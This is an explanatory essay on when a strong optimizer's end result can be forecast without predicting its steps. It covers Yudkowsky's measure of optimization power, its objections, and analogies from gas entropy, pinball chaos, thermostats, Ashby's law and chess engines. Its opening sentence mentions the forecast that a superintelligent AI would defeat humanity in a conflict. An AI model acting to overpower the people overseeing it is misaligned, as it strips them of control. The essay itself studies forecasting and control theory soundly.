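# Predicting that a strong optimizer will hit a small target, and what happens when someone opposes it

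## The argument and the assumptions it needs

An optimizer is a process that tends to bring about outcomes high in some ranking, from many starting points and despite disturbances. A person driving to an appointment is an optimizer, and so is natural selection. An observer who cannot predict an optimizer's next step can sometimes predict where it will end up. People do this when they bet on a chess champion whose moves they cannot predict. Some use the same reasoning to forecast that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would defeat humanity in a conflict.

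Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who worked out much of this reasoning in a series of online essays in 2008, illustrated it with a drive to the airport. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift from a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but is confident even before getting in that the car will reach the airport. The visitor would make the same forecast if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

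Most forecasts work differently. To predict where a billiard ball will stop, a physicist needs its starting position and has to follow it through each collision. The visitor doesn't need to know the starting point or the route, but does need to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets.

### The inference step by step

Stating the inference exactly takes four terms. The outcome space is the set of end states that the forecaster distinguishes. For the drive, it might be all the places the car could be an hour from now. The preference ordering is the ranking that the optimizer's behaviour serves, from least to most preferred outcome. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky writes such a ranking as A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where ~ means that the optimizer is indifferent between two outcomes. The baseline distribution gives the probabilities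 of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or acted at random. A target region is the set of all outcomes ranked at or above a stated level. In Yudkowsky's ranking, D and E form a target region, and so do B, C, D and E.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A certain process is an optimizer, and the forecaster knows its preference ordering.
2. The optimizer is strong: in circumstances like the present ones, it usually brings about an outcome ranked at or above a certain level.
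3. The outcomes at or above that level form a target region with a low probability under the baseline distribution.
4. Therefore the outcome will probably lie in that small region, although the forecaster cannot say which actions will lead there, or which outcome within the region will come about.

The more intelligent Yudkowsky believes someone to be, the more probability he assigns to outcomes that person ranks highly.

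If "strong" only means "will reach the target this time", the conclusion repeats the premise. The claim that an optimizer is strong has to rest on something other than the outcome being predicted, usually a record of earlier results. *Optimization* (2008), the essay in which Yudkowsky first set out the idea, describes using some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants, using those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then using both to predict outcomes not yet observed. The argument is therefore inductive, and it assumes that present circumstances are like those in which the record was made. A friend's record of driving across Chicago supports a forecast about another drive there better than it supports one about a drive across Lagos.

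### Measuring the size of the target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a unit for the smallness of the target. Count the outcomes that rank as high as the one reached, or higher. Divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Where some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, baseline probabilities can take the place of the count, a version that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sets out:

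OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome ranked at or above x)

Here x is the outcome reached, P₀ is the baseline distribution, and OP is the optimization power in bits. Each additional bit halves the baseline probability of doing as well. For eight outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline and with no ties in the ranking, the formula gives these values:

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability of doing as well | Optimization power |
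|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Ties enlarge the target. If the five outcomes in the ranking A < B ~ C < D ~ E are equally likely, reaching D counts as log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.32 bits, because E is just as good.

The scale has no negative values, so a process that picks one of the eight outcomes at random still scores 1.09 bits on average. One or two bits from a single trial are therefore poor evidence that an optimizer was at work. A score of 20 bits is much stronger evidence, because it corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Nobody can calculate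 the exact score for a car, and Yudkowsky concedes that this is true of nearly every problem outside small formal domains. He offers the measure as an ideal that practical estimates approximate.

### How informative the forecast is, and how likely it is to be right

Informal versions of the argument tend to merge two different probabilities of the target region. The region's baseline probability measures how informative the forecast is, since predicting an outcome that would rarely happen by chance rules out a great deal. Its probability given that the optimizer is present measures how confident the forecaster may be. These probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy this evening if nobody touches it, and its owner sets a reliable cleaning robot to work. A tidy room then represents 11 bits of optimization power, even though the owner expected it.

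Suppose a target region has a baseline probability of one in a million, so a forecast that the outcome will fall there carries 19.9 bits. Suppose also that the forecaster is 90% confident in this forecast. That confidence could plausibly come from the optimizer's record of 17 successes in 18 comparable attempts. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of turning a short record into a probability, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, which gives 18/20, or 90%. This calculation doesn't use the baseline probability.

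If the forecaster predicts a better outcome, so that the target shrinks to one in a billion, the forecast becomes more informative, at 29.9 bits. Its probability cannot rise, because every way of hitting the smaller target is also a way of hitting the larger one. The same optimizer hits the smaller target with a probability of at most 90%, and very likely less. Similarly, a visitor who predicts arrival at the airport is more likely to be right than one who predicts arrival with an hour to spare.

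A strong wish to hit a small target does not raise the confidence either. A gambler who bets on one number on a roulette wheel with 37 pockets is aiming at a target of 5.2 bits, and has a 1 in 37 chance of hitting it, whoever the gambler is. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described a spectrum of games with fair roulette at one end, chess at the other, and blackjack, where skill helps a little, in between. The games differ in how much a player's choices can affect the result, which cannot be inferred from the size of the target.

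*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a research post on how to define optimizing systems, raises a puzzle that comes from treating the two probabilities as one. If "small" means "improbable", a region stops being small once an observer believes that an optimizer is aiming at it, so it is unclear in what sense the target is still small. A reader proposed judging smallness without the agent, or with the agent acting at random, and said that the same region then becomes large when the agent is present. The reply accepted the distinction but added that it can be difficult to specify what the probabilities would have been without the agent.

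### Objections to the measure

That difficulty is part of a wider objection, that the number of bits depends on how someone chose to describe the outcomes. If we divide the possible ends of the drive into "airport" and "elsewhere" and count the two equally, arriving at the airport is worth one bit. If we instead divide the region into 1,024 equally counted districts, one of which is the airport, the same arrival is worth ten bits. Continuous spaces may have no natural way of counting outcomes. The *Bridging* post points out that an arbitrary space of configurations has no canonical notion of size, and that the usual extension of entropy to continuous quantities depends on the choice of coordinates.

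Baseline probabilities solve part of the problem. If "elsewhere" has a probability of 99.9%, cutting it into a thousand districts leaves the total at 99.9%. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, finds the choice artificial. The natural baseline for the airport drive has the friend turning at random at every intersection, but the visitor actually expects to arrive whichever turns the friend takes. To use that baseline, the visitor must forget the friend's purpose while keeping every other belief. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would already need a way to detect agents. A reader replied that people do this all the time with sensible results, for instance when they judge a friend's competence against what a typical person would have done. The same reader suggested averaging over all possible trajectories of the system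 as a more neutral baseline.

The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises a similar issue with the example of a taco, which is easy to obtain in Berkeley and hard to obtain in a desert. One participant argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem, since it amounts to knowing which things are hard. In an earlier exchange, another participant explained that Yudkowsky intended a relative measure of how surprised a person would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was around. That reading seems right, though it means there is no single objective number for each optimizer. This has only a limited effect on the forecasting argument, because a different baseline changes how informative the forecast is but not how confident the forecaster is.

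Robin Hanson, an economist, raised a different problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization*, arguing that any behaviour can count as optimizing something unless there is some limit on the preferences considered. Thirty coin flips produce a particular string of heads and tails. If a ranking puts that string first, the result counts as 30 bits of optimization, since the chance of getting it was about one in a billion. Likewise, a rock counts as a perfect optimizer under a ranking that puts its current position first.

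Yudkowsky's reply is based on message length. A sender could describe what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then add whatever data the recipient still needs to reconstruct events. The description is useful only if it makes the whole message shorter. It does not for the coin, because naming the supposedly favoured string takes about 30 bits, the same as reporting the flips. A good description of the friend ("wants to get passengers to their flights, and is good at it") is short and covers every future trip. Yudkowsky adds that the things people usefully describe as optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than the interval between observations, so a ranking inferred from some of the results can be tested on the rest. There must also be no simpler explanation, as there is for a coin that always lands heads.

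This reply works well when there is a series of results to learn from, but it is weaker when the event is unique. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says that the fitted target is not a serious threat to definitions of optimization, but that a good definition must clear the matter up. It also reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet.

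Yudkowsky presents a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader objected that this is the error statisticians associate with p-values. The score uses a tail probability, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what actually happened if an optimizer was present, divided by its probability if none was. If any optimizer in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The reader allowed that the measure works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, and asked for that assumption to be made explicit.

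The objection is correct, and using both of the probabilities distinguished above fixes the problem. Suppose a forecaster fixes the target region in advance and learns only that the outcome fell inside it. The likelihood ratio is then the confidence divided by the baseline probability. With the earlier figures, this is 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the optimizer being present would end with odds of 900 to 1 in favour. The earlier figure of 19.9 bits is close to the correct 19.8 only because 90% is close to certainty.

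Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the same discussion as Hanson that the size of a target is a poor guide to the difficulty of hitting it. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a misleading one. Yudkowsky separates optimization power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, the efficient use of time, computing resources, senses and limbs to do so. Even with this useful distinction, an optimizer that has hit a 40-bit target in one domain may not hit a 20-bit target in another. If the first domain slopes towards its target and the second does not, success in the first is weak evidence of success in the second, so confidence has to come from performance on problems with a similar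 structure.

### What has to hold for the forecast to succeed

Between the claim that an optimizer is strong and the claim that it will hit the target stand four assumptions.

- The forecaster knows the ranking. A visitor who cannot tell whether the friend is heading for the airport or for lunch cannot predict the destination, however well the friend drives. It is also easy to mistake a means for the end. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky observes that a person who drives to the supermarket is really aiming at futures without starvation and would not set out on learning that the shelves were empty. If the airline cancels the flight, a competent friend turns the car round, and the forecast of arrival fails because the friend is competent.
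- The optimizer can reach the target from where it starts. A reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers running identical software, both locked underground on the Moon. One has enough energy to get itself out and the other does not. Their programs are equally good at choosing actions, and their prospects are entirely different.
- The optimizer can correct for disturbances. Readers of *Aiming at the Target* compared a driver who knows the destination with one who merely follows a written list of turns. A single closed street defeats the list. The driver who knows the destination goes round, provided that another road exists and there is time to take it.
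- No opposing optimizer is strong enough to prevent the result. An opposing optimizer is one whose preference ordering conflicts with the first one's and which can act on the same outcome.

The last two assumptions concern what stands in the optimizer's way. There may be nothing, as when the roads are clear. There may be indifferent disturbances, such as roadworks or a thunderstorm, which nobody chose in order to make the visitor miss the flight. Or there may be an opposing optimizer, such as a rival who wants the visitor to stay in the city and can block roads.

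An obstacle can have a very different effect when an opponent creates it than when it arises by chance. Suppose the only way to the airport is over one of three bridges, each closed on one day in ten, independently of the others. All three are closed on one day in a thousand, so a driver who can switch between bridges gets through 99.9% of the time. But a rival who can close three bridges will close these three, and the driver will not get through. Years of successful trips would not have warned an observer of this, because nobody was trying to stop the car on any of them.

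Yudkowsky allowed for such cases in *Aiming at the Target*. He wrote that if a powerful enemy opposes an intelligent agent, he may expect an outcome the agent ranks low, but he will still expect the agent to lose less badly than a less intelligent one would. This forecast is much weaker than predicting that the agent will arrive at the airport. Greater strength still improves the agent's expected outcome, but whether the agent reaches the target region also depends on the opponent's strength and position.

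## A gas, a pinball machine and a thermostat

Some unopposed processes end predictably even though nobody can follow their steps. A gas spreads through its container, a pinball ends in the drain at the bottom of the table, and a room with a thermostat stays near 20 °C. People have compared each of these with the work of an optimizer, but the three forecasts are trusted for different reasons and can fail in different ways.

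### Counting the arrangements of a gas

Suppose 100 gas molecules sit in the left half of a box, behind a partition, and someone removes the partition. Anyone who knows a little physics can predict that the molecules will soon be spread about equally between the two halves, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go.

The prediction comes from counting. A microstate is a complete description of every particle, including its position and velocity. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same large-scale properties, such as the number of molecules on the left. To keep the count simple, we record only which half each molecule is in. The 100 molecules have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Only one of these has every molecule on the left, so if all arrangements are equally likely, the chance of finding the gas there is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. About 10²⁹ arrangements, or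 8% of the total, have an exact 50–50 split. About 96% have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left.

Entropy expresses the size of a macrostate on a logarithmic scale:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microstates in the macrostate, k is Boltzmann's constant and the logarithm is natural. In the simplified count, the macrostate with every molecule on the left has W = 1, so its entropy is zero, while the 50–50 macrostate has an entropy of about 67k. When a gas spreads out and its entropy rises, it moves from a rare kind of arrangement to a common one.

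The forecast gets more precise as the number of molecules grows. The standard deviation of the number on the left is half the square root of the total, which is 5 molecules out of a hundred (5%) or 500 out of a million (0.05%). With a million molecules, the share on the left is between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time, and the chance that it falls outside 40% to 60% is below one in 10⁸⁶⁰⁰. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so its density and pressure hardly fluctuate.

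This works because the predicted macrostate includes nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules, whereas an optimizer's target includes very few of the possible outcomes. On the scale of optimization power, a split between 40 and 60 amounts to about 0.05 bits, while gathering all the molecules on the left would amount to 100. If we applied the gas argument to the atoms of a car, we would conclude with near certainty that they do not form a car. So the analogy supports only the claim that a forecaster can predict a coarse feature of the outcome without knowing the starting positions or the path. It gives no reason to expect a strong optimizer to succeed. Confidence in that has to come from something other than counting arrangements, since so few of them hit the target.

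### When someone has arranged the microstates

The gas argument has its own assumption, that the microstate is typical of its macrostate. An experiment with atomic nuclei shows what can happen when it isn't.

Many nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field their directions rotate, and a radio pulse can start a large number of them rotating in step, which produces a measurable signal. The field is never perfectly uniform, so some nuclei rotate a little faster than others, and the signal fades as they drift out of step. After a time t their directions look mixed, and somebody who counted arrangements would predict that they will stay mixed, because there are vastly more arrangements in which the nuclei point in all directions than in which they all point the same way.

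A second pulse can bring the signal back. It flips the nuclei by 180°, so a nucleus that was 30° ahead of the average is now 30° behind. That nucleus still rotates faster than average, so it catches up in the same time it took to get ahead. At time 2t the nuclei are in step again and the signal reappears as an echo. Similarly, runners who set off together at different speeds would cross the starting line together if they all turned round at the same moment and each ran back at the same speed as before.

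The American physicist Erwin Hahn first detected these spin echoes in 1950. Part of the signal does not return, because the nuclei also disturb one another in ways that the pulse cannot undo. A reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, gives the relative strength of the echo in simple cases as e^(−2t/T₂), where t is the wait before the second pulse and T₂ is the time constant of this disturbance. If T₂ is one second and t is 50 milliseconds, about 90% of the signal comes back.

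The mixed directions contained a hidden order, because each nucleus was ahead or behind by an amount that matched its speed. A description that records only the overall spread leaves this order out. Touchette and Lloyd explain in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that entropy calculated from the full details stays constant under reversible motion of this kind, while entropy calculated from a coarse description usually rises, because the coarse description blurs paths that have separated. The echo breaks no law of physics. The forecast failed because it treated the microstate as if chance had picked it, when an experimenter had prepared it. If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the box, the gas would also run back into the left half. Nobody can do this with a real gas, so it is very safe to treat the gas's microstate as if chance had picked it.

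### Is gravity a genius?

When Yudkowsky presented the airport drive in 2008, a reader objected that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, yet you know the ball will end up in the hole. The reader asked whether gravity was really such a genius for getting it there.

Unlike the evenly spread gas, the drain is a small target, at least if we distinguish outcomes by the ball's position. It takes up so little of the table that a ball placed at random would almost never land in it. The objection is therefore better than the gas analogy.

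One reader replied that gravity never moves water uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later. If a pin traps the ball halfway down, the ball stays there, whereas the friend driving to the airport will head away from it for a mile to reach the motorway. Another reader said the difference is in what the forecaster has to know. We can predict that the ball will reach the drain by chaining together guesses that it is equally likely to go left or right at each pin and tends to lose height. If we guess only that the friend is equally likely to turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, we predict a car wandering around the city. To predict that the friend will reach the airport, we also have to know what the friend is trying to do.

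This second reply seems right, although perfectly accurate probabilities for the friend's turn at each junction would also imply the arrival. Nobody could produce those probabilities without knowing where the friend was going, whereas a rough local model is enough for the ball.

Whether an outcome is rare also depends on what we count. As the ball falls and comes to rest, its energy spreads as heat among the molecules of the table and the air. For an 80-gram ball that drops 10 centimetres, this multiplies the number of microstates by roughly e raised to the power 2 × 10¹⁹. So an outcome that is rare among positions of the ball is overwhelmingly common among arrangements of everything in the room. Once the ball is rolling, the baseline probability that it ends up in the drain is also close to 1, so we give gravity no credit for that outcome, but we do credit a player who keeps the ball out.

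### Chaos and the skilled player

Heninger (2023) argues in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that even an arbitrarily intelligent player could keep the ball in play for only a limited time. The analysis, published by the research group AI Impacts, simplifies the table to three round discs on a flat, frictionless surface. The ball bounces between the discs without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible.

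Consider two possible paths of the ball that run parallel, a small distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they meet it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and they leave at different angles. For a disc of radius R, the angle between the departing paths is at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disc, the paths are at least (2L/R)d apart. After N bounces,

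d_N ≥ (2L/R)^N × d₀

where d₀ is the initial separation. With discs of radius 2 cm that stand 5 cm apart, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one path could hit the centre while the other missed altogether. More precise aiming helps very little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after four bounces, and a millionfold improvement buys about eight more. Beyond that, quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the position more precisely without making the velocity less certain.

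Heninger concludes that chaos, the rapid growth of small uncertainties, limits skill, because someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan to do consistently well. But Heninger also observes that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals avoid the parts of the table where the ball behaves chaotically. They catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

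Critics argued that the calculation limits only what a player can achieve by launching the ball and then standing back, whereas real players keep intervening. Suppose a mechanism could locate the ball to within a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it before the next one. The error would grow to about five millimetres, and the following nudge would remove most of it. Such a mechanism could keep the ball between the discs for a thousand bounces without being able to predict where the ball would be twenty bounces later. One critic gave the example of fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple control systems hold extremely chaotic hot plasma in place.

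The critics are right on the main point, that a system can be hard to predict without being equally hard to control. The ceiling still applies to anyone who has to aim once and wait, and to a controller that loses contact with the system or reacts too slowly. It therefore matters a great deal which outcome a forecaster tries to predict. Nobody can say which disc an expert's ball will touch a minute from now, but it is reasonable to bet that the ball will still be in play.

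### Feedback

A thermostat keeps intervening in a simple way. It measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on if the reading falls below 19.5 °C and off if it rises above 20.5 °C. Engineers call this feedback because the result of earlier actions determines the next one.

Suppose the heater warms the room by 3 °C an hour, and the room loses 0.1 °C an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 10 °C outside, the room loses about 1 °C an hour.

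| Outside temperature | Heating on for | Heating off for | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 19.5–20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 19.5–20.5 °C |
| −5 °C | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 19.5–20.5 °C |
| −15 °C | All the time | Never | Settles at 15 °C |

If we don't know what the weather will be next Tuesday, or whether someone will hold a party or open a window, we can't predict when the heating will come on. We can still be confident that the room will be within half a degree of 20 °C, provided the weather does not turn colder than −10 °C, the point at which the heater can only just keep up. The heating times are unpredictable because the thermostat adjusts them to offset changes in the weather. If the heating ran on a fixed timetable, we could predict the heating times exactly but would have to guess the room temperature.

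A reader argued in the discussion of the airport drive that predicting a consequence without predicting the actions isn't mysterious, since every control system allows it. We know exactly how a thermostat selects its actions and roughly how a driver does, but we know almost nothing about how a chess champion does, so we rely on past results. The thermostat seems a better analogy than the gas or the pinball machine. It keeps the room in a narrow temperature band that the room would rarely occupy otherwise, because its actions depend on how far the room is from that band.

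AI safety researcher Alex Flint has proposed a definition that covers such cases. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system, so the optimizing system here is the room together with its heater and thermostat. A person building a house, a growing tree and a ball in a valley also qualify. Billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. An isolated gas hardly qualifies either, since its evenly spread configurations make up almost the whole basin.

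The definition also gives a better answer to the question about gravity. A ball rolling into a valley counts as optimization, but only weakly, because a low wall would stop it. If we add a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom, the ball will get past the wall too. Flint measures how strongly a system optimizes by the range of disturbances it can withstand, while Yudkowsky measures the improbability of the result.

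One critic pointed out that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a disturbance can stop the system from reaching the target only by pushing it out of the attractor's basin. This is correct, so the question becomes where the edge of the basin lies. Flint observes that adding a robot makes the system withstand more obstacles but also creates new weak points, since a tiny change to the robot's circuits can disable it or even reverse its goal. Similarly, a thermostat can cope with a blizzard but fail if one wire is cut. If an electrician connects it the wrong way round, so that warmth switches the heating on, it will drive the room away from 20 °C.

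### How many disturbances a regulator can handle

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He found a simple limit on what any regulator can do, and presented it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) through a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020) reproduces the rules. Both players can see a table of outcomes. D picks a row, and R sees which row it is and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where they cross, and R wins if it is the letter *a*.

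For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and starts at 0. A disturbance turns it forward by anything from 0 to 7 steps. The regulator sees where the dial has stopped and may turn it forward by 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps, with position 0 following position 7. It can always bring the dial back to 0 after an even disturbance, but after an odd one the best it can do is bring the dial to 1 every time. With four responses, the regulator can therefore reduce the eight possible outcomes of the disturbance to two.

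No cleverer strategy would leave only one. With a given response, different disturbances leave the dial in different positions. Each combination of a response and an outcome can therefore come from at most one disturbance. One outcome and four responses account for at most four disturbances, so eight disturbances need at least two outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it in logarithms, with an extra term:

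V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, for example when the walls of a house smooth out gusts of wind. In bits, the dial has V(D) = 3, V(R) = 2 and K = 0, so V(E) is at least one bit, which means at least two outcomes.

The law applies only if the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. If the dial had a lever that returned it to 0 from any position, one response would deal with all eight disturbances. A regulator with few responses can therefore still work well. Having many responses does not guarantee success, because they may be the wrong ones. The regulator also has to detect the disturbance before responding, or the dial could still end up in any of the eight positions.

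### What information can buy

Touchette and Lloyd found how much the act of looking is worth. They use Shannon's measure of entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which gives the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. For W equally likely states it equals log₂ W, so apart from the units it is the same quantity as the entropy of a gas. Their theorem compares a controller that observes the system (closed-loop) with one that acts blindly (open-loop):

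ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that the observing controller achieves. ΔH_open is the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which measures how much each reveals about the other. Each bit of information about the system can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

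Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it. If the states are equally likely, the entropy is one bit, and a blind controller cannot reduce it. A controller that sees the state can switch every 1 to a 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. Turning the eight-position dial without looking also removes no entropy. A controller with four responses can use at most two bits of information, so it can reduce the dial's initial three bits of entropy to one at best, which agrees with Ashby's law.

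The theorem also applies to chaotic systems. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action lets uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep uncertainty from growing. Between the three pinball discs, uncertainty grows at least fivefold, or 2.3 bits, with each bounce. To keep the ball within a five-millimetre window, a mechanism must measure the ball's position to within a millimetre at each bounce, and no amount of computing can replace that measurement.

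The post *Do-Divergence* applies a closely related theorem to the box of gas and Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door between the two halves to let molecules through in one direction only. A demon that worked the door without looking would leave the gas evenly spread. To gather n molecules on one side, the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with its observations of the molecules. For 100 molecules that is 100 bits, the same number we found by counting arrangements. The demon can collect the information gradually, by watching only the area around the door.

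A piston can push the whole gas into the left half with no information about individual molecules, by passing entropy to its surroundings as heat. The term ΔH_open allows for blind actions like this. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define it as the largest entropy reduction that blind control can achieve. Where one blind action can reset everything, as the lever does for the dial, the theorem no longer shows that a successful controller must have observed anything.

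Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. A faulty thermostat that holds a room at exactly 5 °C leaves no more uncertainty about the temperature than a working one that holds it at 20 °C. Touchette and Lloyd also say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

### When someone chooses the disturbance

So far the disturbances, like weather, have not been chosen to make the regulator fail. Suppose that the target is position 0 and that 99% of ordinary disturbances turn the dial by an even number of steps. The regulator with four responses then succeeds 99% of the time. But if the disturbance is chosen by someone who wants the regulator to fail, like the rival who closes all three bridges to the airport, that person can turn the dial by one step every time. The regulator then never succeeds, although it works exactly as before and has the same options.

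An average guarantee weights each disturbance by how often it occurs, so a rare failure hardly affects it. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the most harmful disturbance that anyone can bring about, however rare it would be in nature. If p(d) is the probability of disturbance d and L(d) is the resulting loss, the average guarantee limits Σ p(d)L(d), while the worst-case guarantee limits the largest L(d). The limit on information does not turn an average guarantee into a worst-case one, because it concerns uncertainty over a probability distribution. When the opponent turns the dial by one step every time, the dial always ends at 1, so the entropy of the outcome is zero even though the regulator always misses its target.

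The gas argument's guarantee also holds only on average. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements split the molecules almost evenly, but someone who could place each molecule individually could choose one of the exceptions.

An opponent can also interfere with parts of a system that the weather doesn't affect. Someone who wants a cold room can put a warm lamp next to the sensor instead of waiting for a night of −15 °C. The thermostat registers 21 °C and keeps the heating off while the rest of the room cools.

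A regulator can sometimes have a worst-case guarantee. If it could turn the dial by any number of steps from 0 to 7, it would return the dial to 0 after every possible disturbance, whether chance or an opponent chose it. Position 0 would then be a forced outcome, one that the regulator can bring about whatever the opponent does. The guarantee would cover only the disturbances on the list, so it would not hold if the opponent could jam the dial or stop the regulator from seeing.

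Most real opponents are somewhere between the weather and the worst case, because they have to find the harmful disturbance before they can use it. If an opponent hasn't noticed that odd numbers matter and turns the dial by a random number of steps, the four-response regulator still hits its target half the time.

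## Chess against a weaker player

A forecast that a chess player will reach a target can be reliable even though the opponent looks for the most damaging reply to every move. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and "Mr. G", a grandmaster with no prospect of winning the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their levels of skill apart. If someone shows him a position and asks what either player would do, he can only look for the best move he can find, so his guess is the same for both.

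The game can end in a vast number of positions, some won by Kasparov, some drawn and some won by Mr. G. (Resigning counts as reaching a lost position.) Yudkowsky puts more probability on the positions that Kasparov has won. This prediction makes his belief that Kasparov is the better player testable, since a long run of wins for Mr. G would count heavily against that belief.

The size of this target depends on the baseline. Suppose a player of Mr. G's own strength replaced Kasparov, and 60% of such games ended in a draw. Each side would win 20% of the time, so a win for Kasparov is a target of only 2.3 bits. If the replacement picked legal moves at random, a win would be almost impossible, so the target would be far smaller and measure many more bits.

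### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The contrast between moves and results becomes precise in a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match.

1. An onlooker gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and can do this for any position. The onlooker need not be good at chess. Someone with no idea at all could give each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37, and someone who knows a little would give less to moves that throw away a piece.
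2. An engineer builds a second machine, RandomBlue, which picks every move at random with exactly those probabilities.
3. In any position, the onlooker's forecast of the next move is now the same for both machines.
4. The onlooker plays a game against each machine, and expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Yudkowsky first described such a machine in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with Kasparov in Deep Blue's place. He pointed out that it would play worse than he does himself. He always makes the best move he can see, but the machine often makes a different one, because he isn't sure Kasparov would choose his. RandomBlue will also make at least one terrible move in about a third of 40-move games if the onlooker gives such moves a 1% probability at each turn.

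The strength of a machine that imitates a chess player depends on how precisely its builder can predict that player. Perfect predictions of Kasparov would produce a machine that played exactly like him. With imprecise predictions, a machine imitating Kasparov could lose to one imitating Yudkowsky, which one reader found odd.

### Why the two forecasts are consistent

A simplified game shows how an onlooker can make identical forecasts of two players' moves but opposite forecasts of the result. Suppose the game turns on ten critical positions, each with two plausible moves, one that keeps the win and one that loses. The onlooker understands some chess, so the move that looks better to them is right 80% of the time. Deep Blue always finds the right move. The onlooker therefore gives the better-looking move a probability of 80%, and RandomBlue plays it 80% of the time.

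| What happens in one critical position | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the better-looking move, which is right | 80% | 64% |
| Plays the better-looking move, which is wrong | 0% | 16% |
| Plays the worse-looking move, which is right | 20% | 4% |
| Plays the worse-looking move, which is wrong | 0% | 16% |

Both machines play the better-looking move 80% of the time, but Deep Blue always chooses the right move, while RandomBlue does so only 68% of the time. If the ten positions are independent, RandomBlue chooses the right move in all ten in 2.1% of games. The onlooker, who would always play the better-looking move, would do so in 10.7%.

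Deep Blue's choices depend on which move is right, which the onlooker doesn't know, while RandomBlue's depend only on what the onlooker already knows. A list of probabilities for each move doesn't show this difference, just as a record of how often Maxwell's demon opened its door wouldn't show whether a molecule was coming.

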